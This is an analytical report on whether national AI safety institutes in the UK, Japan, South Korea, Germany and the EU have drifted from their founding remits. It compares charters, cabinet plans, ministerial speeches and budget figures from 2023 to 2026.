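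Kyle offered an explanation that would mean the change was not drift. In the letter he pointed to a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. That is a good reason to do more security testing, but it does not explain why the institute should stop looking at bias, since models were still producing biased answers. A gradual rise over 18 months also does not explain why the announcement came in mid-February 2025. Meyer linked the timing to American politics, because US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that week that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The texts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

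Kyle's other explanation was that his department dealt with bias through separate programmes. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. These programmes could replace part of the institute's work on bias. But the founders had wanted the institute to test the most advanced models for bias, and ministers could not learn whether the newest chatbot discriminates from a scheme that helps firms build fairer software. Kyle did not say who would take over those tests.

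Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, had raised this problem on the day of the announcement, telling Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had previously promised to tackle through the institute. The letter identified who was responsible for the subject but only partly explained who would do the work.

### Web pages, defence and the critics

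The institute's website also changed in several ways that matched themes in Vance's speech, according to Politico reporting cited in Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. For example, Rachovitsa writes in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that officials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare", and wrote about keeping the public safe and secure where they had once mentioned public accountability.

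Web pages are the weakest kind of remit document, but these edits are consistent with stronger documents. Removing "unequal outcomes" fits Kyle's decision on bias. The move from impacts to resilience could matter more. A researcher who studies impacts asks what harm an AI system does to people, while one who studies resilience may take the system as given and ask how society can cope with it. On its current website, the AI Security Institute describes this second kind of work as making society more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

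The same page does not support Rachovitsa's broader conclusion that the British institute, like its American counterpart, now focuses only on security risks. Its research areas include alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), control (how people can oversee systems that do not), autonomy, and human influence (how AI could sway people's views and reduce their independence). Of the social harms in the 2023 paper, manipulation remains, under the heading of human influence. Bias and privacy are absent from the list, though the institute presents the listed areas only as examples.

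Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "security". In 2023 the UK government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from people who want to disrupt, damage or steal them. Rachovitsa used a similar definition. Kyle used the word for serious harm that people could do with AI, including fraud, and then added the risks from the models themselves. By the 2023 definition, the renamed institute would be a small cybersecurity laboratory, which is not what Kyle described. The name changed more than the remit did, because ministers also changed what they meant by "security".

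The renamed institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, saw this as a sign that the government was turning toward the use of advanced AI in defence. She warned that such models have security holes and that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. She mainly feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear the models before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators independent of industry partnerships.

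The texts give her objection limited support. Kyle described the laboratory's role as helping to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, which has both peaceful and military uses. He did not ask the institute to help the armed forces adopt AI. The founders had already planned to draw on the "defence and national security community", and Kyle's letter described the cooperation in the present tense, as something already under way.

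Her concern about industry is harder to dismiss. The press release that renamed the institute also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using its models in public services. The government assigned that agreement to a different team, the Sovereign AI unit. This followed the division made in 2023, when the department kept the search for new uses of AI in the public sector and gave the institute the safety research. Testing and promotion were therefore formally separate, but both teams belong to one department and answer to one minister. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in the release that his company would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

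Another critic, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told UKTN (2025) that the change at the institute was a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He thought the government risked leaving decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms. The founding paper supports him on one point, because it had proposed research on bias in training data, which Kyle did not mention.

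Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, made the opposite complaint for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI, and she was disappointed that ministers had strengthened their focus on "narrow AI risk". Her disappointment is evidence that the government had not turned the institute toward promotion, since a supporter of promotion should have been pleased if it had.

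Second-hand summaries can get the direction of a change wrong. The OECD dates the renaming of the UK's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute to January 2025 and explains it as a sign of a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. But the government announced the new name in February, and the original remit already covered both. Someone who relied on the OECD's summary would record an expansion, while the primary texts show that crime was added to the remit and bias was removed.

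### South Korea's institute and its law

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, the month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the law called on the Minister of Science and ICT to establish, designate or operate a safety institute that would research and analyse risks and work with others on safety. Because the institute predates the law, the baseline for judging drift should include the 2024 plans as well as the statute.

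South Korea's plans for its institute already combined safety with competitiveness. In May 2024 the Asia Business Daily reported that the country would found the institute both to take a leading position in the global AI race and to limit AI's potential harm. At the opening, the first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised policies and technology to assess and prevent risks, and help for Korean companies in reducing the risks that hold back their global competitiveness, as the Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported. As in Japan, officials who speak about helping industry in 2026 are repeating an aim the founders stated.

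The law has a similar mixture. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the statute, gives its purpose as protecting human rights and dignity and improving the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness. Article 12 is devoted to the institute. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. This safety purpose is broad enough to include accidents and crime.

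Translations can mislead. In an English version of its announcement, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute as part of a "promotion system". The Korean expression usually means the arrangements for carrying out a policy, so it does not imply that the institute is a promotional body.

Setting two versions of the Act side by side gives a clearer result. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) published the headings of the original law, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) published those of the version amended in January 2026. Article 12 keeps its number, its heading and its place beside the articles on national strategy. The National AI Committee has become a Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The later version also has three articles whose numbers (17-2, 22-2 and 22-3) show that lawmakers inserted them after the original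 text:

- Article 17-2 supports the cost of using AI products and services.
- Article 22-2 covers the creation and support of AI research institutes.
- Article 22-3 covers research institutions for "securing AI technology".

All three are in the chapter on developing technology and industry. Lawmakers added to the promotional part of the Act without moving or renaming the safety institute. This is some evidence that the government's priorities shifted toward promotion, but only weak evidence about the institute's own mandate. Because text can change under an unchanged heading, a full comparison has to go through Article 12 line by line. In Korean budgets, money for "AI research institutes" may now go to bodies that have nothing to do with safety.

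The details are in decrees, which the government can change without a vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation* reports that the ministry consulted the public from 12 November to 22 December 2025 on a draft covering how the government would designate and operate the institute. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records that the government issued the decree on 21 January 2026 and amended it on 20 July. A change of mandate that outsiders would miss is most likely to be made in the decrees, because few people outside the country read them.

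The law may also limit what the institute can do. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, asked the National Assembly to amend Article 12 to authorise evaluations of AI systems after their release. If ITIF is right that this authority is missing or unclear, a lack of such evaluations would reflect a limit in the original law, not drift.

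The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* web page lists "national security risk response" and advice to companies among the institute's policy tasks, along with research on AI ethics and the assessment of AI's effects. The page gives no sign that the security task has replaced any social research. Rachovitsa quotes the institute's director as responding to the British and American changes by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The remark comes only from a speech, but it is consistent with the statute.

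### The EU AI Office and the Omnibus

The AI Office also predates the law that gives it power. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the AI Act entered into force. The decision placed the Office in the Commission's department for digital policy and tasked it with developing ways to evaluate general-purpose AI models and watching for unforeseen risks. It also instructed the Office to support the development and use of trustworthy AI, with economic growth and competitiveness among the aims. Because promoting AI was an official task from the beginning, finding it in a later speech or work programme is not evidence of drift.

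The AI Act added authority over companies by making the Commission the only body that can enforce its rules for makers of general-purpose models. The Commission does this through the Office, which can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw its model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2026 for enforcement to begin.

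In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. Critics focused on the package's delays to some companies' duties, but it would also expand the Office's authority. The 2024 Act already let the Office supervise an AI system if the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as when a developer runs a chatbot on its own model. The Commission proposed to make the Office solely responsible for most such systems, so that national authorities would no longer share the task. It also proposed that the Office supervise AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

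As proposed, the Omnibus widened the Office's powers and separately postponed duties for companies, so an observer who treated the whole package as a retreat would misjudge the Office's mandate. The proposal shows what the Commission wanted, but only the text that the European Parliament and the member states adopted in 2026 can change the Office's authority. The provision to compare in the two texts is Article 75, which divides supervision between Brussels and the national authorities. Wider powers also don't guarantee that the Office will do more work. If it gained hundreds of chatbots to supervise but no extra staff, it might spend less time on each.

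### Germany's unfinished mandate

The German institute does not yet have a settled remit to drift from. Pralle and colleagues traced its scope through a series of official texts and found that it widened over a single summer. The National Security Council's decision of 8 June 2026 seems to refer mainly to the cybersecurity problems that advanced models pose for Germany. Wählisch notes that Germans had been debating whether criminals could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to attack the country's financial system. The security scope therefore reflected a new capability as much as a political preference.

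The government then described a "virtual" institute, a nucleus of existing capacities at the BSI and the BNetzA that would cover safety as well as security. In early August a digital ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed that this nucleus was already working and would be expanded step by step. Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister, spoke of an institution with a wider range of subjects and more capacity, and the ministry announced a second phase of expansion.

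In its announcement of 31 August, the government widened the institute's task in two more ways. The institute is to evaluate the opportunities of advanced models for Germany as well as the risks, and to pass security-relevant findings to companies and civil society. The mention of opportunities goes beyond the Seoul Statement of Intent. It could mean little more than balanced reports on what a new model can do, but it could also lead the institute to promote models by recommending them to German industry.

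Officials have been clearer about what the institute will not do. It will have no regulatory role, and the BSI has confirmed that it will not supervise the market. Never ordering a company to fix a model would therefore be consistent with the institute's mandate.

German interest groups still disagree about the rest. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. The choice between these plans would determine whether the institute departs from its mandate by studying biased hiring software or by not studying it.

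Whether the institute appears to have drifted therefore depends on the baseline. Any work on accidents would go beyond the June decision, while an institute that did only cybersecurity in 2028 would have abandoned part of the task set in the August announcement. The August text is the better baseline until the government adopts a permanent charter, because it is later, more complete and closer to what the government is building. Pralle and colleagues discuss turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government. German law requires such a company to state its purpose in its articles of association, which would give later observers a fixed text.

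### France, Singapore, India and the international network

France, Singapore and India have no statute of this kind for their institutes. The four bodies in France's INESIA each have their own legal tasks. An outsider has to read the founding announcement together with those four remits, and a change in one of them could alter INESIA's work without any new text about INESIA. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre kept its older research aims alongside its new role. India's government announced an institute that would work through a network of universities and other partners. In all three countries, ministers could redirect the work with a new announcement, and the change might first appear in the partners' projects.

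In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Rachovitsa wrote that an earlier proposal by the United States and the UK to rename it had failed. The members may have objected to the name proposed then rather than to renaming the network.

The new title drops the word "safety", but it describes the members' joint testing of AI models fairly well. The network also has no legal authority for a new name to change. Participation in the tests is better evidence of commitment than the name. According to Rachovitsa, the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests, which happened before the renaming, while the UK helped to lead both. The two governments used similar language about security at that stage, despite their very different records of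 cooperation.

### Vague and unwritten remits

A vague remit can hide drift because almost any work will fit it. The British institute's mission is to minimise surprise, and its founders allowed it to "adjust its activities" within that mission. An institute that studied only AI-assisted fraud could claim to be preventing surprises about fraud. The four evaluation areas are a much better baseline because they are specific enough for an outsider to notice when one disappears, although they were only "likely" to guide the early work and would probably expand. South Korea's statutory purpose is also vague. An institute that protects lives, bodies and property could work only on medical software one year and only on fake investment schemes the next.

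A safety body cannot breach a commitment that nobody wrote down. Several German proposals would have the new institute study chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the risk of losing control of AI systems, but the government's announcement leaves the limits of the long-term mandate open. If the institute never studies loss of control, its critics may have good reason to complain, but they will have no official promise to cite.

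## Instructions from ministers and cabinets

Ministers can change what a safety body does without rewriting its remit by giving it an order, assigning it tasks in a national plan, or making a speech about what they want from AI. An order binds the body itself, a plan mostly binds ministries that then have to pass the work on, and a speech is not binding. News reports often treat all three as policy despite these differences.

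### How to check each kind

Orders are the easiest instructions to check, because they are either carried out or not. If a government moves an institute to another department, an outsider can see which department publishes the institute's letters, pays its staff and answers for it in parliament.

A national plan covers the whole government, so it may give a safety body only a few lines. An outsider should list each task with the ministry responsible and any number or deadline, then check whether the task appears in that ministry's next budget request and in the next edition of the plan. If a number disappears between editions, the ministry may have met the target or the cabinet may have given up on it, and only staff or spending figures can show which. A task with no ministry assigned is a weak commitment because nobody is accountable if it isn't done.

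The verbs in a minister's speech matter most because they show how firm a commitment is. Anyone can check by the evening whether a minister has published a document promised for that afternoon, but a minister can keep a promise to "explore" a new law without taking any further action. It helps to set a waiting period, such as six months, and then look for an order, money or a new task that was not already under way when the minister spoke.

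### Japan's two plans

Japan's AI Act of 2025 provides for a national plan, which the cabinet in principle reviews each year. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. Both are available in provisional English translations, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) and *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026).

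A headquarters led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member, follows up on the plans. The cabinet named the ministries responsible for each measure and usually marked one as the leader. The Cabinet Office leads the work to strengthen J-AISI, so the instructions reach the institute through that office and other ministries. The cabinet did not set a budget for J-AISI in either plan.

The first plan's overall aim was to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The cabinet wrote that Japan lagged behind in using AI and investing in it. It also wrote that risks such as wrong answers, discrimination, crime and cyber-attacks made the public anxious, and that dealing with these risks would encourage people to try AI. The plan had four policies: adopting AI, developing it, governing it so that people can trust it, and adapting society to it.

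J-AISI came under the third policy. The cabinet promised to strengthen the institute so that the government could evaluate models, identify risks and act on them. It also ordered that the staff be roughly doubled immediately, with the British institute as the benchmark. The staffing target was the only part of the instruction that an outsider could measure. In its summary of the plan, the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) recommended watching for "tangible outcomes".

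Seven months later, the cabinet gave J-AISI a longer and more specific list of work.

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluate their technical aspects and identify risks | Evaluate the most capable models proactively, to deter threats to national security | Expanded, with a security purpose |
| Hacking ability of models | Security in general | Collect information and run evaluations | Made specific |
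| "Broader appropriateness" of models | Part of the evaluation system built around J-AISI | Not mentioned in J-AISI's tasks | Silence |
| Guidelines | A task for ministries | Safety and security guidelines, including for AI agents, as part of strengthening J-AISI | Added |
| Incidents and weaknesses | Not mentioned | Collect and share information, including in a crisis | Added |
| Use of test results | "Necessary measures" | A mechanism for feeding results into rules and the work of ministries | Made specific |
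| Staff | About double, immediately | Recruit more technical experts | Number removed |

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The cabinet said it revised the plan mainly because these agents were spreading rapidly and could carry out cyber-attacks on their own. The new tasks closely match those abilities, so new capabilities are a good explanation for most of the change.

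On paper, J-AISI's safety tasks grew. The cabinet's second plan called for facilities where J-AISI can run its own AI evaluations, whereas the original intention was to draw on tests from partners abroad. This change moves the institute away from its original design, but toward more testing.

The purpose of the testing also narrowed. The cabinet listed large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions, which can happen without an attacker, among the risks of AI agents. But it tied the evaluation of the most capable models to national security. If J-AISI tests these models only for their usefulness to hackers and terrorists, its security scope will have grown at the expense of its safety scope. Tests of bias or fairness would have fit naturally under the first plan's reference to "broader appropriateness", so the absence of that reference deserves attention in the next edition.

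Other bodies received some of the work on social harm. The Children and Families Agency leads a measure to help young people use AI safely, and the Cabinet Office leads an expansion of advice services for people whom AI has harmed. Neither measure was in the first plan. Each has a named owner, which makes it easier to check whether the government is doing the work elsewhere.

### Adoption, development and trust in the plans

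Counting the numbered measures under each policy gives a rough idea of the balance between promotion and trust. A few measures appear twice.

| Policy | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 15 (24%) | 18 (23%) |
| Development | 17 (27%) | 26 (33%) |
| Governance and trust | 12 (19%) | 17 (21%) |
| Society and skills | 19 (30%) | 19 (24%) |
| Total | 63 | 80 |

Development gained the most, and governance gained a little. The count shows no retreat from trust, but it gives single-line measures the same weight as large programmes. One measure in the second plan, a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, involves twelve ministries and agencies.

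In both plans, the cabinet tied safety to promotion by giving almost the same reason for governing AI, which was to support a cycle of wider use and further innovation. However, it gave J-AISI no promotional task. Both plans call for facilities to test the "performance and trustworthiness" of AI, but they list these under development and do not assign them to J-AISI. Running performance tests that Japanese companies could use to sell their models would be a real step toward promotion for J-AISI.

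Short versions of a plan can give the wrong impression. The one-page overview that opens *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) mentions J-AISI only under international cooperation, next to a plan to hold an AI summit in Japan. The institute's evaluation tasks appear four pages later, so someone who read only the overview might conclude that J-AISI had become a diplomatic body.

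The results of the first plan are less clear. In July the cabinet wrote that the government had strengthened J-AISI, but it gave no staff figure and called for more recruitment. The ministry may have met its target and wanted to go further, or it may have missed the target.

### The UK's change of direction in 2026

The British government's language on AI changed quickly in 2026. In June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, opened London Tech Week with plans for computing capacity under British control, AI skills training and ways to keep fast-growing firms in the country, as City AM's *Starmer* reported. Andy Burnham was about to replace him, and Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

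The UK government under Burnham announced an AI Taskforce on 24 July to promote growth and spread AI through public services. The announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is almost entirely about the opportunities of AI. One sentence near the end contains an order to move responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses the taskforce.

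The government appears to have carried out the order. In October the institute issued a press release jointly with the Cabinet Office, and in November the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). These publications are only indirect evidence of who is in charge, but they are consistent with the move. The order brought the institute closer to the prime minister without giving it new tasks or powers. It also kept testing and promotion together, as they had been in the science department.

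A British minister can tell the institute to test a model but cannot make an American company hand it over. In September, Donald Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with UK testers until US labs had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the White House and regained access, LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reported. If the institute had published fewer tests that autumn, the cause could have been Trump's request rather than mission drift.

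When an opposition leader asked him about the missing access, Burnham still described AI as both a risk to national security and a possible source of solutions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### The October speech

Narayan spoke at Imperial College London on 12 October, his first speech since Burnham gave him a seat in the cabinet. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the country should build machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". He promised that the AI Security Institute would have a significant role in technical standards and that the government would publish a first view of the priorities that afternoon.

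The government's other commitments that day differed in strength. According to the UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was already evaluating the latest models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In *Minister on AI, comment* (Professional Security, 2026), Narayan said the work with the Centre would cover how to contain such incidents and support the people affected. The government assigned the search for weaknesses in its computer systems to three ministers, not to the institute.

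Ministers were vaguer about the law, saying they would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against several risks, including loss of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this as a firm promise to amend the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

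Later events supported her. At the end of November, Burnham's office announced an amendment to the bill, but it only committed the government to review whether the new cyber rules should cover government services. The amendment did not address loss of control, the subject that had drawn attention in October.

### The November statement

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems. Britain would lead the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wanted its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four principles for it:

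- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this was a statement of aims, but it also included work for the institute.

| Date | Work for the institute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Evaluate the latest models | Already under way |
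| 12 October | Help plan the response to incidents involving AI agents | New joint task, no timetable |
| 30 November | Publish its letter to the prime minister on the risks | Done the same day |
| 30 November | Publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami | New task with a deadline |
| 30 November | Offer evaluations to companies and expertise to other countries | An offer that they can decline |

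Loss of control was one of the founders' original concerns. Peter Kyle kept it in the remit only in vague terms in 2025, but by late 2026 it was prominent again, at the centre of the prime minister's policy.

The October measures also extended the 2025 shift toward security, since most of them concern cyber-attacks. Kyle's decision to remove bias from the institute's work still stands, because none of its new tasks concerns bias. Narayan did speak about social harm, including intimate images that people make with AI without the subject's consent, but he presented this as work for himself and another minister. Of the three changes, the autumn statements reversed only the one in emphasis on loss of control.

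### South Korea and the European Commission

South Korea's science ministry has said that the country's AI law is not meant to stop AI development. This matches the law's stated purpose and does not add or remove any tasks for South Korea's institute.

In autumn 2026 the European Commission's technology chief defended both enforcing the AI Act and supporting innovation. The AI Office already had both tasks, so this was not a change. An outsider would learn more from a decision that favoured one over the other, such as an instruction to move staff from supervising companies to helping start-ups.

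### What followed the words

Orders, money or new tasks should follow ministerial speeches more often than by chance if the speeches lead to real change. The known cases are too few for a proper test, but they differ by type of statement.

| Statement | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's election promise of binding rules for leading AI developers, UK | Promise | No bill by December 2025 |
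| Renaming of the UK institute, February 2025 | Ministerial statement | A new criminal misuse team |
| First Japanese plan, December 2025 | Plan | The cabinet reported a stronger J-AISI but gave no staff figure |
| German council's decision, June 2026 | Order | The institute opened on 31 August |
| Transfer of the UK institute, July 2026 | Order | The institute was working with the Cabinet Office by October |
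| Second Japanese plan, July 2026 | Plan | Too early to judge |
| Narayan's speech, October 2026 | Speech | New money 12 days later; no amendment on loss of control by the end of November |
| Burnham's statement, November 2026 | Speech with tasks | A letter the same day; standards still due |
| South Korean ministry and European Commission on innovation | Statements of aim | No known order, money or new task |

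The two orders produced visible results within about three months. Labour's pledge of binding rules for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models is the clearest failure, and in this case even a manifesto pledge was a weak signal. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList opinion piece by a supporter of the pledge, blamed "competing priorities" for the missing bill.

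On 24 October, 12 days after Narayan's speech, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Officials had probably been discussing the money before he spoke, since a government rarely settles a budget in 12 days. The speech and the funding therefore probably count as one piece of evidence, even though they look like the best example of words leading to action. The funding does make it more likely that Narayan meant what he said.

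Prime Minister Burnham's tougher language in November was as much a response to the institute's advice and recent events as a cause of new work. The institute's letter was dated the day before he spoke, and he based his warning on its conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he also said there had been more AI-assisted cyber-attacks that month than in the previous six months combined.

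Speeches are also a poor guide to what ministers will do later. In July, the government's announcement made it reasonable to expect that the institute would become part of a programme for spreading AI. Three months later, ministers gave it more money to guard against threats. Burnham called the speed at which AI had risen up the agenda since July "unbelievable". Manthorpe's report that AI was not a priority for Burnham may have been accurate when written, but it was out of date within five months.

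The direction could change again because the compact depends on other governments. According to an Associated Press report on WSOC-TV, Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. If the G20 rejects the compact in 2027, British ministers may stop talking about human control while the institute continues to study it. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to an instruction that survives a change of minister or a second budget than to the latest speech.

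## Budget lines

Spending is a stronger sign of a body's priorities than a speech or a new name, but reported figures for AI safety bodies are easy to misread. News stories often give a total without the number of years it covers, and two stories published days apart may describe the same money.

### How to read a figure

Governments do not always spend what they announce. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the AI Security Institute until July 2026, spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). An underspend can be a delay, as when a £95 million payment for the Met Office's supercomputer slipped from 2024-25 into 2025-26, according to DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*. It is therefore safer to compare plans with accounts over at least two years before concluding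 that ministers have withdrawn their support.

The period a figure covers matters just as much. HM Treasury's press release *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute with no stated period. The £120 million could cover one year or four.

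Inflation also reduces what a fixed sum can buy. The real value of a budget is its cash value divided by the rise in prices:

real value = cash ÷ (1 + inflation rate)^years

Suppose a government pays an institute a flat £66 million a year while prices rise by 3% a year. After three years, the annual payment is worth 66 ÷ 1.03³, or about £60 million at today's prices. The institute has lost 8.5% of its budget in real terms, although no minister announced a cut. This assumes the institute's costs rise in line with general prices, which may be wrong for costs such as computing and AI researchers' salaries.

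A growing total can also hide a change of purpose. An institute might spend £20 million on bias and loss of control and £30 million on tests for hacking and weapons, then, three years later, £15 million and £65 million respectively. Its budget would have grown by 60%, while its spending on bias and loss of control would have fallen by a quarter. DSIT's papers list the AI Security Institute's budget as a single line, so they can show how much ministers planned to spend on it but not how the institute divides the money.

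### The UK institute's money since 2023

| Amount | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Initial budget | From 2023, end not stated |
| £66 million | Original plan for one year | 2025-26 |
| £69 million | Revised plan for the same year | 2025-26 |
| £240 million | Spending Review settlement | 2026-27 to 2029-30, at £60 million a year |
| £360 million | Total in a news report of May 2026 | Not stated |
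| £120 million | Addition in the October 2026 Budget | Not stated |

The clearest figures are in the research plans that DSIT (2025) published in October, which allocate the institute £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years. The period runs to 2029-30 because HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set investment budgets a year further ahead than day-to-day budgets, and DSIT counts research as investment.

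Ministers announced the £240 million in 2025, but none of it was for that financial year. An opinion piece in Mint described it as money the institute got in 2025 and gave the institute's annual budget as about £66 million. A reader could easily conclude that the institute had received several years' income at once.

The £360 million figure comes from a New York Times article, carried by The Indian Express, that described the institute as backed by that much government money. In the official figures, the initial £100 million and the later £240 million total £340 million, or £406 million with the £66 million for 2025-26. The settlement and the new Budget money total exactly £360 million, but the article appeared five months before the Budget. Until someone explains the figure, it should stay out of any series.

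The £100 million figure is also uncertain. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the country's own institute, gives it as the British institute's initial budget but does not say how long the money was meant to last.

### Whether the renaming cost the institute money

DSIT's accounts do not allow the ideal test, which would compare the institute's spending before and after the government renamed it in February 2025. In its supplementary estimate, DSIT recorded no research spending by the institute in 2024-25 and explained that the institute was established at the start of 2025-26. But the institute had opened in November 2023, and DSIT called the £66 million "continued investment" when announcing it. Most likely, the institute received its own line in the research budget in 2025 and its earlier costs were recorded elsewhere. The 100% increase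 in DSIT's table therefore does not reflect growth in the institute's spending.

The institute's initial budget of £100 million doesn't show whether its annual budget rose or fell after the renaming. If the £100 million covered the two financial years before April 2025, it came to £50 million a year, and the annual budget later rose. If the institute spent most of it in one year, the annual budget fell.

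The plan for the years after the renaming cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million, its original allocation for 2025-26, to £60 million, a fall of 9% in cash. At 3% inflation, the £60 million planned for 2029-30 would be worth about £53 million in 2025-26 prices, 19% less than the original allocation. Over the same years, DSIT expected its total research budget to grow in real terms. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million a year.

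DSIT described the institute's £60 million as enough to maintain its current operations, which suggests that ministers did not intend to wind the institute down or plan for it to grow with the technology. They could still change the allocation, because DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money between programmes. The department later raised the plan for 2025-26 to £69 million.

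The October 2026 Budget appears to have reversed the cut. The government added £120 million to the £240 million, while about £44 million would have been enough to keep the institute's real budget at £66 million through 2029-30, assuming 3% inflation. If the government spreads the £360 million total evenly over the four years, the institute will have £90 million a year, worth about £80 million in 2025-26 prices by 2029-30. The institute would be worse off than in 2025-26 only if the money had to last much longer.

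The institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, so its accounts for the next few years will need careful reading. If its budget moves too, the DSIT line will fall to zero even though nobody has cut its funding. Readers could also count the new £120 million twice, because the Treasury announced it on 24 October and the chancellor, John Healey, presented it again in the Budget on 28 October.

### Whether the new money was for security

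DSIT's *Performance report* attributed the institute's new name to its focus on the risks that AI poses to national security. It described the £66 million more broadly, as money to help the institute give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is close to the institute's founding purpose.

After the renaming, smaller sums also went to work beyond security. The institute's first Challenge Fund under its new name, worth £5 million, covered human oversight of autonomous systems as well as misuse, according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes announced the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human values. Japan's Cabinet Office put this fund at about ¥3 billion (roughly £15 million at the exchange rate in its paper), though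 not all of that is British money. Both programmes support work on loss of control, but neither is evidence of continued spending on bias, which Peter Kyle had ruled out as a focus.

The Treasury listed the £120 million under the heading "AI Security", but tied it to research, technical standards and testing new systems, which could all serve either safety or security. It reserved none of the money for cyber or biological threats, loss of control or social harm. The institute's managers can therefore decide how to divide it, and their choices will be better evidence of drift than the heading.

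New AI capabilities are a plausible reason for the increase. The Straits Times reported that concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. Those incidents happened early enough to have influenced a Budget decision. Governments and companies also shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but this was only two days before the announcement, too late to explain the decision.

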